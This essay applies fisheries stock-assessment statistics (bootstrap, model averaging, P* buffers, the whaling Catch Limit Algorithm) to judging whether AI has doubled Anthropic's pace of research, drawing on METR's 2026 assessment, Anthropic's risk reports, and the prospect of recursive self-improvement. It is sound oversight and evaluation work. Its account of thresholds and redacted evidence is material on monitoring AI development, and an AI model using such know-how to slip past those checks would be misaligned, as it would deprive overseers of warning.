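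Bayesian estimation captures the random error in the data. If analysts assign priors to quantities they would otherwise fix, such as natural mortality, which Dunn and colleagues fixed for orange roughy, it also captures uncertainty about those quantities. Bayesian estimation doesn't account for the possibility that the model has the wrong structure. Better data can replace some priors. Maunder and Piner say in *Depletion Estimation, Stock–Recruitment Relationships, and Interpretation of Biomass Reference Points* that tagging studies could help with some of the uncertain quantities, but the link between spawners and young fish will remain uncertain.

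### A regression with a change of slope

When the baseline is a past rate, analysts can estimate the old and new rates together by fitting a line that bends. For an index of AI capability, the model is

score = a + b·t + c·(t − t₀)₊,

where t is a model's release date, t₀ is the date of the bend, and the last bracket counts as zero before t₀. The slope before the bend is b, which is the baseline. The slope after it is b + c, so

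R = (b + c)/b = 1 + c/b.

Standard software reports the errors in b and c and their covariance, which is everything Fieller's method needs. Franz notes that ordinary regression can underestimate a slope if the horizontal variable is measured with error, but here that variable is the release date, which is known exactly.

An analyst might find strong evidence that progress has sped up (c > 0) but little evidence that its pace has at least doubled (c ≥ b). Testing whether c − b is positive checks for doubling without dividing by an uncertain baseline.

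The two fitted lines meet at the bend, which causes the negative correlation between their slopes mentioned earlier. If scores are evenly spaced and the two periods are equally long, the correlation is about −0.6. This correlation makes the ratio less precise, but joining the lines also makes each slope more precise, and the two effects nearly cancel. At a true ratio of 2, the ratio's standard error is only about 4% smaller than with two separately fitted lines.

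This regression captures the scatter of individual models around the trend. The usual standard errors treat t₀ as known, so they are too small if the analyst tried many dates and kept the one that fitted best. They also assume that progress followed two straight lines and that each model's deviation from the trend is independent, which is doubtful when one company's successive models share much of their training. In the last section, starting METR's baseline in 2019 or in 2023 gave ratios of 2.3 and 1.5, and no standard error from such a regression would include that difference. The same caution applies to METR's interval around its estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic.

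### The bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates an interval for the ratio by repeated resampling instead of a formula. Given scores for 30 AI models, a computer draws 30 at random with replacement, so some models can appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the ratio from this sample and repeats the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the ratios forms the interval. The method does not require a normal distribution, and it works even for complicated calculations.

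Resampling the models captures the error that comes from having this particular sample of models, but not any error that all the resamples share. For example, if the baseline years were unusually slow, every resample contains the same slow years.

Bootstrapping is also unreliable when the baseline is uncertain. In the laboratory trial, about one resample in 180 would contain no control-group successes, so calculating the ratio would require dividing by zero. Franz found that standard bootstrap intervals miss their stated confidence level when the baseline isn't clearly different from zero. Hwang's version avoids this by resampling the quantity in Fieller's test, X − rB divided by its standard error, and then solving the same quadratic equation, so its intervals can be unbounded. With fewer than about 15 observations, both versions give intervals that are slightly too narrow, and the early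 years of AI progress may not contain 15 models.

### Averaging over rival models

The methods so far give the error within one model. If several models are plausible, analysts can fit them all, give each a weight, and combine the results. The total variance is then the average variance within the models plus the variance between their estimates. Suppose two equally weighted models put the acceleration ratio at 1.4 and 2.2, each with a standard error of 0.2. The average is 1.8 and the combined standard error is

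√(0.2² + 0.4²) = 0.45,

more than twice what either model would have reported alone.

The orange roughy assessment shows how this can settle a decision. The estimated chance that the stock was below 10% of B0, the hard limit, was 1%, 91%, under 1% and 14% in the four runs. With equal weights the average is about 27%, so the stock has not breached the hard limit under the 50% rule. To reach 50%, managers would have to give more than 95% of the weight to the two runs that used the 120 kHz echosounder. The average chance of being below 20% is 91%, and it is at least 72% under any weights. Managers who disagree about the echosounders could therefore agree about both limits, unless one side was almost certain that the 120 kHz runs were right.

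Choosing the weights is difficult. Statisticians can derive them from how well each model fits, but only if every model uses the same data. The four runs did not, so their weights are a matter of judgment. Averaging also captures only the disagreement among the included models. If every model omits the same process, as the review panel suspected for orange roughy, they will agree and still be wrong.

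That disagreement can be large. *Empirical validation of integrated stock assessment models to ensuring risk equivalence* compares 1,440 versions of one stock assessment with a Bayesian analysis of its main version. The 1,440 versions tended to show an overexploited stock, while the Bayesian results clustered towards a healthy one. A manager who saw only the Bayesian analysis would have seen the uncertainty within one model, but would have had little idea that most of the other versions showed an overexploited stock.

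### How much repeated assessments disagree

Fisheries scientists can find out more directly how wrong a careful estimate can be. They assess the same stock every few years, so they can compare an estimate for a given year with later estimates for that same year. *A meta-analytic approach to quantifying scientific uncertainty in stock assessments* (Ralston, Punt and colleagues, 2011) compared estimates this way for 17 stocks off the US west coast, using 81 full assessments. It excluded routine updates, in which scientists add new data but can change little else.

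Pacific whiting had the most assessments, with 15. It is among the stocks with the most data, yet the estimates of its spawning biomass in 1985 ranged from 1.2 to 5.9 million tonnes.

For each stock and year, the team took the logarithms of the competing biomass estimates and measured how far each was from their average. They pooled these deviations, using up to 20 years per stock, and found a standard deviation of 0.36, equivalent to a CV of 37%. The CVs reported in the individual assessments averaged 18% for the latest biomass, so the disagreement among assessments was about twice the typical reported error.

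The result did not depend much on the method. Before pooling, the average across stocks was 0.34, and it stayed between 0.34 and 0.37 when the team used only the last 15, 10 or 5 years. Dividing each assessment's biomass by another's gave 0.38. In that version the team had to divide the spread by √2, because the ratio of two equally uncertain, independent estimates has twice the variance of either one (the variance formula with ρ = 0).

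The stated errors are smaller because they describe only how well the data determine the biomass if the model's structure is right, natural mortality has its assumed value, and the scientists chose the right data and weighted them correctly. The next assessment may change any of these, and may also have different authors, reviewers and software. Shortspine thornyhead, a deep-water rockfish, had the smallest stated error of the 17 stocks, at 9%, and the largest disagreement between assessments, equivalent to a CV of about 116%. Most of that disagreement arose when new information changed one assumption, about which sizes of fish the boats catch.

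Ralston and colleagues describe a related paradox, in which assessments of the stocks with the least data often report the smallest uncertainty. Scientists fix more of the model's quantities for these stocks because they can't estimate them, and fixed quantities add nothing to the reported uncertainty. An AI developer with only a handful of early models could make the same mistake by fixing the shape of the trend and then reporting a narrow interval.

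Even 37% is a lower bound. Successive assessments share much of their data, so they are less independent than the calculation assumes, and the figure covers only biomass. Privitera-Johnson and Punt (2019), in *Estimating among-assessment variation in overfishing limits*, point out that catch limits also depend on the sustainable fishing rate and on the stock's future, not its past. US officials have since raised the figures they use to set the buffer below the catch limit, and according to the National Marine Fisheries Service (2019) the allowance now grows with the time since the last assessment.

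The team also did not measure the error in current biomass as a share of B0, which is the error that matters for a relative threshold. If B0 had the same error as current biomass, 0.36, the share's error would be 0.51 if the two errors were independent and 0.23 if their correlation were 0.8. The correlation is probably positive when a new assessment changes the value used for natural mortality, which affects estimates for the whole history of the stock, and weaker when it only adds a recent survey.

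Comparing assessments also can't detect an error that they all share. Lenfest Ocean Program's *Buffers for Scientific Uncertainty in Stock Assessments* reports that a later study of stocks around the world found little evidence of bias between assessments. But assessments can agree on average and still all be too high. Wiedenmann and Jensen's *Uncertainty in Stock Assessments Impacts Harvest Rates* found that since 2004, New England boats had caught 29% less than their targets on average, yet the share of the fish they removed was 151% above target. The main cause was that assessments had overestimated the number of fish. For a single stock with those averages, the true biomass would be about 28% of what managers had assumed. The 151% is an average of ratios, so a few very small stocks may have inflated it.

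AI progress has no comparable history of repeated assessments. The nearest substitute would be to give several teams the same benchmark results, let each choose its own baseline years, index and model, and compare the ratios they report. The spread would measure how much the ratio depends on those choices, but not any error introduced by the benchmarks.

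## Whether Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled by October 2026

Anthropic's 2026 policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the company's pace of AI progress, provided that AI causes the doubling. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR put Anthropic's acceleration ratio, its recent pace of progress divided by its pace in an earlier period, at 1.9. METR measured both paces on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Because 1.9 is so close to 2, whether the company reached the threshold depends on which years form the baseline, how much of the speed-up AI caused, and whether only that part counts.

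### Evidence from the spring

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models carried a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish it.

That evidence included a survey of Anthropic staff who used the model. METR thought the answers showed little about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and its own earlier research had found that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. The argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it. METR accepted that the risk was low based on evidence from after the model's release, including its own evaluations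 and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic had also relied on internal research tests and on internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR saw some of this material through other work with the company, but the public saw only summaries.

In April, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the document describing its tests of the model, that it was still "well short of" a point where AI had doubled the company's overall pace of progress for a sustained period. It also said AI was helping more with engineering than with research judgment. Thomas Kwa of METR, who quotes the statement, points out that Anthropic's method isn't public.

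### From lines of code to the pace of research

Kwa made his own estimate around the end of June, from a figure that Anthropic had published. Its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. That doesn't mean eight times as much research, because researchers also think, write, talk to colleagues and run experiments. If code output has grown by a factor M, and researchers used to spend a share β of their time on code, Kwa's simplest model puts the growth in a researcher's total output at

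U = M^β.

He calls U the researcher uplift. With M at 8 and β at one half, it is 2.83.

The model assumes that AI helps only with code, and that researchers divide their time in whatever way produces the most research. It also assumes that extra code can partly replace other work, but the estimated uplift depends little on how well it does so. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved time away from coding, so AI must have made each remaining hour of coding far more productive to give eight times the output. They will have moved time into coding if it is a good substitute, and a smaller gain per hour then explains the same output. Over most of the range that Kwa considers, the uplift stays between 2.75 and 2.91.

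The quality of the code matters more. In a METR experiment in early 2025, programmers wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI (95% interval 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code is equally padded, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold. Kwa also allows for AI helping less with the most important code, and gets an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Researchers may also be writing programs that they wouldn't have written by hand. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and he warns that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

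Even so, a researcher who gets 2.5 times as much done won't make progress 2.5 times as fast, since experiments also need computing power. Kwa uses a rough rule from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher:

overall speed-up = U^0.55 × C^0.45,

where C is the growth in computing power. To find AI's effect alone, set C to 1. An uplift of 2.5 then speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7, and a doubling takes an uplift of about 3.5. Kwa also gives the growth in code per person for two earlier quarters, so the same calculation can show how AI's effect may have changed.

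| Quarter | Code per person, as a multiple of 2021–2024 | Researcher uplift | Overall speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last of 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| First of 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| Second of 2026 | 8.0 | 2.8 | 1.8 |

These figures don't adjust for padded code. Kwa's adjustment lowers the last one to between 1.4 and 1.5. By either measure, AI had not doubled Anthropic's pace by June. That is consistent with the company's April statement, though "well short" seems to overstate the gap if the figures aren't adjusted.

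Staff gave much higher figures. In an Anthropic survey in March 2026, the median respondent said AI had multiplied their output by four, which under Greenblatt's rule would already have more than doubled the overall pace. By October, informal Slack polls averaged around 12 for the most capable internal model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Taken literally, a factor of 12 would make overall progress almost four times as fast.

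METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and an individual's gain is not the same as the company's. People can also be wrong about the direction of the effect. In METR's 2025 experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa thinks inexperience with the tools explains part of that, and Anthropic's staff are experienced. But the rise from 4 to 12 in seven months compares answers to different questions, so it is a poor basis for any particular ratio.

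### The August risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, focused on Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI was making its research significantly faster and Claude wrote a large majority of the code the company merged. But it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI.

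That comparison uses a different baseline from the policy's, which is the progress of 2018–2024. Nobody can observe the August baseline, which is the progress Anthropic would be making now if its staff had no AI to help them. It resembles dynamic B0, the size today's fish stock would be without fishing. The two comparisons can give different answers about the same company in the same month.

Thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the power to request an outside review of the August report but had not used it. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway, as part of a larger investigation, and saw both the public version and a private one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July carried a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it "plausible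 that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". METR also concluded, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

METR's two findings are compatible, since a company can pass an early warning well before its models become dangerous. But the second is awkward for Anthropic. In May, METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but complained that there was too little evidence for it. By November, METR said that the published evidence gave too low an estimate of the quantity the threshold measures.

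### What METR saw, and what Anthropic removed

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and training efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, and documents on work that AI had done on its own. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.) METR also interviewed about 15 key staff and met often with the two Anthropic researchers it worked with most. In a few cases, Anthropic judged the information too sensitive to share.

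METR then wrote about 100 pages, from which Anthropic could remove anything that wasn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether the findings depended on the removed material, and several of the important findings did.

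Outsiders must therefore rely on METR's judgment more than METR considers ideal. They have some reason to trust it. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it free use of their models, partly for its own research. Its staff also seem to have changed their minds during the work. According to thezvi, the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year, so the evidence that led them to report a doubling was probably persuasive. However, METR used an index that Anthropic built and data that Anthropic supplied, so its estimate is less independent than a measurement by a second team with its own benchmarks.

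### The estimate of 1.9

METR found that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Treating that interval as a probability distribution gives a roughly 40% chance that the ratio is above 2. So there is strong evidence that progress sped up, but little evidence about whether the ratio is above or below 2.

Much depends on models the public has not seen. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes its own higher figure to including newer, unreleased models. thezvi argues that someone looking only at released models can still describe the past year as one large jump at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged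 rate of progress, but that the internal models rule this out. Including those models also means that a few late observations can change the slope substantially.

Researchers without access to Anthropic can't repeat the calculation, but they can test the models it sells. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's evidence from public models and concludes that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure.

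METR's overall judgment is less precise than its statistical result. It thinks Anthropic is "likely" improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times that pace. The range from 1.3 to 3 is METR's judgment, based on more than the scatter of the benchmark scores, although some accounts call it a confidence interval.

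METR gives several reasons its estimate could be too high. The AECI consists mostly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI companies may be improving fastest on those. Some of the speed-up may have causes other than AI. Anthropic's early growth, from 2023 to 2025, may also have been unusually slow. If a normal pace for those years would have been 10% faster than the one METR measured, the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.7. If a normal pace would have been only 5% slower, the ratio rises to 2.

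The estimate could also be too low. Some of the growth rates METR examined had recently risen further, and gains on the AECI had sometimes understated the models' real-world effect.

An average over a year also doesn't show how the pace changed during that year. If the pace jumped to 1.9 times its old level in October 2025 and stayed there, it never reached 2. If it instead climbed steadily from its old level over the following 12 months, it would have had to reach 2.8 to average 1.9, and it would have passed 2 around May 2026. That would fit METR's suspicion about the July models, and the pace would have been well above the threshold by October 2026.

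### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez considers other explanations, such as a wave of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough. These may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since. The code figures are consistent with this, since they imply that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.3 at the end of 2025.

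METR's best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. It calls the number very uncertain, and Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it. Taking it at face value, the pace has risen by 0.9 of the old pace, and AI caused

0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

of that. The old pace plus AI's contribution is therefore 1.72, which is below 2.

The August comparison, of progress with AI against progress without it, gives a lower number. Other causes account for the remaining 0.18, so without AI the company would now be moving at 1.18 times its old pace. The ratio is

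1.9 / 1.18 = 1.61.

This is close to the 1.7 implied by Kwa's central estimate, which he based on lines of code instead of benchmark scores. The match is partly luck, because his figure is for the spring and METR's 80% is for October.

Both results are too close to 2 to show reliably whether AI's contribution amounted to a doubling. If AI's share is exactly 80%, its contribution reaches a doubling at a total ratio of 2.25 under the first calculation and 2.67 under the second. METR's interval includes both ratios.

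A good argument against counting only AI's contribution is that faster progress leaves safety testers less time, whatever causes it. Kwa imagines Anthropic's computing power growing eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.5. AI would then have only just doubled the pace, so the threshold would be just within reach. But under Greenblatt's rule, overall progress would be about 5.1 times as fast, leaving testers about a fifth of the time for each step. Excluding other causes keeps ordinary growth from triggering a warning about automated research, but Anthropic then needs a second measure for the lack of time.

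### Which years form the baseline

METR and Anthropic use different baseline years. Anthropic's policy refers to 2018–2024, while METR's overall judgment compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* also quotes METR as saying that the past year brought as much benchmark progress as October 2023 to October 2025, a baseline that starts slightly earlier.

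The difference matters because AI progress across the industry sped up near the start of METR's period. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to each of four measures of capability and tested which best predicted held-back data. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models. Epoch AI had estimated a 90% speed-up on its own index, beginning in April 2024. METR's baseline therefore comes mostly from after the speed-up, while Anthropic's comes mostly from before it.

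If Anthropic's pace changed as the industry's did, its average from March 2024 to October 2025 was about 1.7 times its average from 2018 to 2024. Multiplying METR's result by this ratio converts it to the policy's years.

| What the developer compares with 2 | Against METR's baseline | Against 2018–2024, if Anthropic matched the industry |
|---|---|---|
| The whole current pace | 1.9 | 3.2 |
| The old pace plus AI's part of the increase | 1.7 | 2.2 |
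| The current pace divided by the pace without AI | 1.6 | 1.6 |

The bottom row doesn't change, because both of its paces are from 2026. In the other two rows, the older baseline moves the result from just below the threshold to above it, without any new evidence about 2026.

The figures in the right-hand column are rough. Anthropic was founded in 2021, so it has no pace of its own for 2018, and the earliest unreleased model that METR mentions dates from 2022. The policy refers either to the whole field's progress in those years or to a shorter period than it states. If Anthropic was unusually slow from 2023 to 2025, as METR suspects it may have been, its pace rose by less than the industry's in 2024 and the conversion factor of 1.7 is too large. If the factor is less than about 1.4, the middle row falls below 2.

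### Cotra, METR and McCandlish

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from her colleagues' assessment and Anthropic's policy that the threshold "has already been crossed". She is right if the policy compares Anthropic's whole pace of progress with that of 2018–2024, or if it adds only AI's contribution to that earlier pace. On METR's central figures, she is wrong if the policy compares the current pace with what it would be without AI. The April wording, an "AI-attributable doubling", fits either of the last two readings. Anthropic's original phrase about compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one fits a comparison with the past more naturally, so Cotra's conclusion seems the better one. But her conclusion depends on a conversion to the 2018–2024 pace that nobody has checked with Anthropic's own data.

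METR as an organisation is more guarded. It thinks a doubling is likely, though its staff disagree, and says only that it's plausible the pace had doubled by July. It also saw no significant bottleneck that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work and it isn't confident in that conclusion. If the acceleration continues, the difference between a 1.9-fold and a 2-fold increase will soon stop mattering.

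Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day METR published. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He said AI was speeding up the company's research, but that it was "hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying that explaining what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster.

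He did not say whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold, but he promised a report "in the coming weeks" with the company's analysis of its pace and its position under the policy. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic planned that by the time it crossed the threshold, it would have taken specific steps to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development. For outsiders to check its position, the company would have to name the baseline years and say whether it is comparing its pace with the past or with what its pace would be now without AI. It could disclose both without showing competitors how to build a better model.

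## Setting the trigger ahead of the limit

A developer that waits for a measured ratio of 2 will often act late. If the true ratio is exactly 2, about half of all estimates will fall below 2, however careful the analysts are. Lowering the trigger to 1.9 or 1.5 makes a late response less likely, but the developer will also act more often when the true ratio is still below 2. How far to lower it depends on the size of the measurement error and on how harmful acting late is compared with acting unnecessarily.

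The limit itself should stay where it is. Pew Charitable Trusts advises fisheries managers to base limits only on the biology of the stock, and to consider economics when setting the target. If managers built a safety margin into the limit, nobody could tell whether a limit of 25% meant that stocks fail at 25%, or that they fail at 20% and the managers added 5 points for safety.

### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

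Let p be the probability, given the measurement, that the true level has passed the limit. Let C_false be the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Acting is a mistake only if the limit has not been passed, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. The expected cost of not acting is p × C_miss. Acting is therefore cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

The probability at which the developer should act depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm, so nobody has to estimate the absolute harm of a catastrophe. If the two are equally bad, the developer should act once a crossing is more likely than not. If a miss is four times as bad, it should act once the probability of a crossing reaches 20%, and if a miss is 19 times as bad, at 5%.

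The formula also works backwards, from a chosen percentage to the ratio it implies. New Zealand treats a limit as breached when the probability is above 50%, which implies that the two mistakes are equally bad. But a closed fishery there stays closed until the stock has a 70% chance of being above the soft limit. The threshold for keeping it closed is therefore a 30% chance of being below, which implies that a miss is 70/30, or about 2.3, times as bad as a false alarm. Officials may never have considered this ratio, but if they find it absurd, they have a reason to change the percentage.

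This rule simplifies by assuming that missing a crossing by a little is as bad as missing it by a lot, and that the decision is final. But a developer that can measure again in three months might reasonably wait, provided little harm can happen in the meantime.

### An accepted probability of overfishing

US fisheries managers use a method called P* ("P-star") to decide how large a buffer to leave for uncertainty. Since Congress revised the main fisheries law in 2006, regional councils have had to set annual catch limits, which under federal guidelines should allow for scientific uncertainty. Scientists first estimate the overfishing limit, which is the catch that would result this year from fishing at FMSY, the rate that gives the largest sustainable yield. The council then chooses P*, the acceptable probability that the permitted catch exceeds the true overfishing limit.

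If the error in the estimate is normal on a log scale, with standard deviation σ, then

permitted catch = estimated overfishing limit × e^(σz),

where z is the point on the standard normal curve that has a share P* of the area below it. At a P* of 0.5, z is zero and there is no buffer. At 0.40, z is −0.253. With a σ of 0.36, which Ralston and colleagues took from the disagreement among repeated assessments, the multiplier is e^(−0.091), or 0.913, so the catch is cut by about 9%. At 0.45 the cut is about 4%.

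Even that σ is implausibly small for many stocks because they have too little data. Scientists advising the Pacific council agreed that these stocks could not be better understood than the well-studied ones, so they doubled σ for stocks with moderate data and quadrupled it for stocks with poor data.

| Data on the stock | σ | Cut at P* = 0.45 | Cut at P* = 0.40 | Cut at P* = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
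| Rich | 0.36 | 4% | 9% | 17% |
| Moderate | 0.72 | 9% | 17% | 31% |
| Poor | 1.44 | 17% | 31% | 53% |

For 2011 the council chose a P* of 0.45 for the data-rich stocks and, with some exceptions, 0.40 for the rest. By the cost rule, 0.45 implies that overfishing is only about 1.2 times as bad as giving up catch needlessly. That seems lenient, but one year of overfishing is rarely a disaster, and the council also cut catches for other reasons. The buffer left 96% of the overfishing limit for both sablefish and canary rockfish, and other considerations lowered the final catch limits to 77% for sablefish and 17% for canary rockfish.

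The method's main attraction is that it separates the technical choice of σ, which scientists make, from the policy choice of P*, which the council makes. Some councils blur this division. As of 2019, the Gulf of Mexico council calculated P* for its best-assessed stocks from a table that scores the information and uncertainty in each assessment, according to its *Inventory of ABC Control Rule Tier Systems*. Uncertainty then affects the buffer through both σ and P*, and nobody can tell from the buffer how much risk the council wanted to take.

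The same council has a stranger rule for some unassessed stocks. It sets the overfishing limit at average recent landings plus two standard deviations, and by default permits a catch of the average plus one standard deviation. If landings average 100 tonnes with a standard deviation of 10, boats may take 110 tonnes. If the standard deviation is 40, they may take 140. More erratic records lead to larger permitted catches, whereas a buffer should reduce the catch when uncertainty is greater. The rule may do little harm, because the council uses it only where experts think the stock is in little danger, for instance because landings are small compared with the stock's size.

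### The whaling percentile

Whaling scientists faced an extreme version of the problem. One reason cited for the pause in commercial whaling in the early 1980s was that scientists could not calculate safe catch limits with the methods they had (Hammond and Donovan, 2024). The International Whaling Commission spent eight years developing a new procedure, which it adopted in 1994. Its core is a formula called the Catch Limit Algorithm.

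Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder (2006), in *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm*, set out how it works. A computer considers many combinations of three unknowns: the stock's productivity μ, its current size as a share D of its size before whaling, and the bias in the surveys. For each combination it calculates the catch limit that would apply if those values were true. With P for the number of whales today,

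- L = 0 if D is 0.54 or less;
- L = 3μ(D − 0.54)P if D is above 0.54.

With 100,000 whales and a productivity of 0.02, the limit is 1,200 whales if the stock is at 74% of its original size, 600 if it is at 64%, and zero if it is at 50%. The computer weights each combination of these values by how well it fits the catch history and surveys, and this gives a probability distribution of catch limits. The permitted catch is a chosen percentile of that distribution.

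The most cautious version that Aldrin and colleagues tested sets the permitted catch at the 40th percentile of the distribution for the right limit. This corresponds to a P* of 0.40, because the computed chance that the right limit is lower than the permitted catch is 40%. But the version then in use for minke whales in the north-east Atlantic used the 52nd percentile. Above the 50th, a wider distribution can raise the permitted catch instead of lowering it, and Aldrin and colleagues call such values conceptually problematic. The Fisheries Agency of Japan reports that Japan calculated its 2019 limits for sei and Bryde's whales with the Norwegian version of the algorithm at a tuning level of 0.6, which in Aldrin and colleagues' work also corresponds to the 52nd percentile.

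Much of the procedure's caution comes from two other rules. Catches stop when the stock falls to 54% of its original size, and the algorithm treats the surveys' standard errors as four times their stated size. For a simple lognormal distribution, raising the standard error from 0.2 to 0.8 would move the 40th percentile from 5% below the median to 18% below it.

The choice of percentile also matters less as surveys accumulate and the distribution narrows. Aldrin and colleagues found that raising the percentile from the 40th to the 80th lowered the stock after 300 years only from 78% to 70% of its original size. To lower the stock further, they had to increase the multiplier of 3 in the formula. A margin for uncertainty should shrink as the uncertainty does, but managers who want a permanent margin have to build it into the formula.

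### A trigger for doubled AI progress

The same method gives a trigger for a developer whose limit is twice the past pace of AI progress. If the measured ratio has a normal error σ on a log scale, the developer should act once the ratio reaches

trigger = 2 × e^(σz),

where z now corresponds to the probability from the cost rule. If a miss is four times as costly as a false alarm, that probability is 20% and z is −0.84. The ratio of four is an assumption, but it has a rough precedent. Ralston and colleagues note that one US method for protecting marine mammals bases the permitted number of deaths on the 20th percentile of the latest abundance estimate.

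METR's 95% interval for Anthropic's acceleration is 1.5 to 2.8, which gives a σ of about 0.16 (ln(2.8/1.5) divided by 2 × 1.96) and a trigger of about 1.75. This σ doesn't include uncertainty about which years belong in the baseline. An independent baseline error of 25% would raise σ to about 0.30 and lower the trigger to about 1.55.

| Cost of a miss, as a multiple of a false alarm | Act when the probability exceeds | Trigger, σ = 0.16 | Trigger, σ = 0.30 |
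|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 33% | 1.87 | 1.76 |
| 4 | 20% | 1.75 | 1.55 |
| 9 | 10% | 1.63 | 1.36 |
| 19 | 5% | 1.54 | 1.22 |

METR's estimate of 1.9 is above both triggers in the row for a ratio of four. With the smaller error, it gives about a 37% chance that the true ratio exceeds 2. At that probability, waiting is better only if a miss is less than 1.7 times as bad as a false alarm. Two people can accept the same measurement and still disagree about whether to act because they weigh misses and false alarms differently, and more data on the pace of progress may not resolve that disagreement.

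The cost ratio also depends on what the developer would do when the trigger is reached. Unnecessary extra testing is a small loss, while an unnecessary halt to training could be a very large one. A developer could set a separate trigger for each action, for example extra testing at 1.55, tighter security at 1.75 and a halt at 2. Fisheries managers do something similar when they reduce fishing gradually as a stock shrinks. Pew describes this as a continuous set of triggers.

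The most questionable assumption behind these figures is that a confidence interval can serve as a probability distribution for the true ratio. Reading it that way means starting with no opinion about the ratio. Suppose an analyst had instead expected a ratio of 1.5, give or take 30%. Combining that with METR's result gives an estimate of 1.8 and a 23% chance of exceeding 2, which is still just enough to justify acting if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm.

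The calculation also assumes that errors are symmetric on a log scale. METR's interval extends further above 1.9 than below it, and using only the upper half to estimate σ raises the probability from 37% to about 40%. This asymmetry matters less than the choice of σ or the cost ratio.

### Planning for a wrong model

P* and the triggers above assume that analysts know how large their errors are. *Identifying limit reference points for robust harvest control rules in fisheries management* (Da-Rocha, García-Cutrín and Gutiérrez, 2024) examines what managers should do if the model itself may be wrong, using robust control theory. Managers choose a fishing rule to keep the stock and the fishing rate near their targets. An imaginary opponent then distorts the model to make the rule perform as badly as possible, but the distorted model must stay within a set distance of the managers' own. The robust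 rule is the one that performs best under the worst distortion.

One way to set that maximum distance is to include the models that the data can't reliably tell apart, such as those where a statistical test would pick the wrong model 10–20% of the time. When there is little data, many models qualify, so the opponent has more to choose from.

In Da-Rocha and colleagues' model, a constant fishing rate is never robust. Greater doubt raises the biomass at which fishing stops and makes the fishing rate fall more steeply as the stock approaches that point. Their practical rule assumes that the number of young fish varies three times as much as managers believe. Under this rule, the fishing rate should fall by 2% for every 1% that biomass falls below its target, reaching zero when biomass is half the target. If the target is BMSY, the stock size that gives the largest sustainable yield, the limit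 is half of BMSY.

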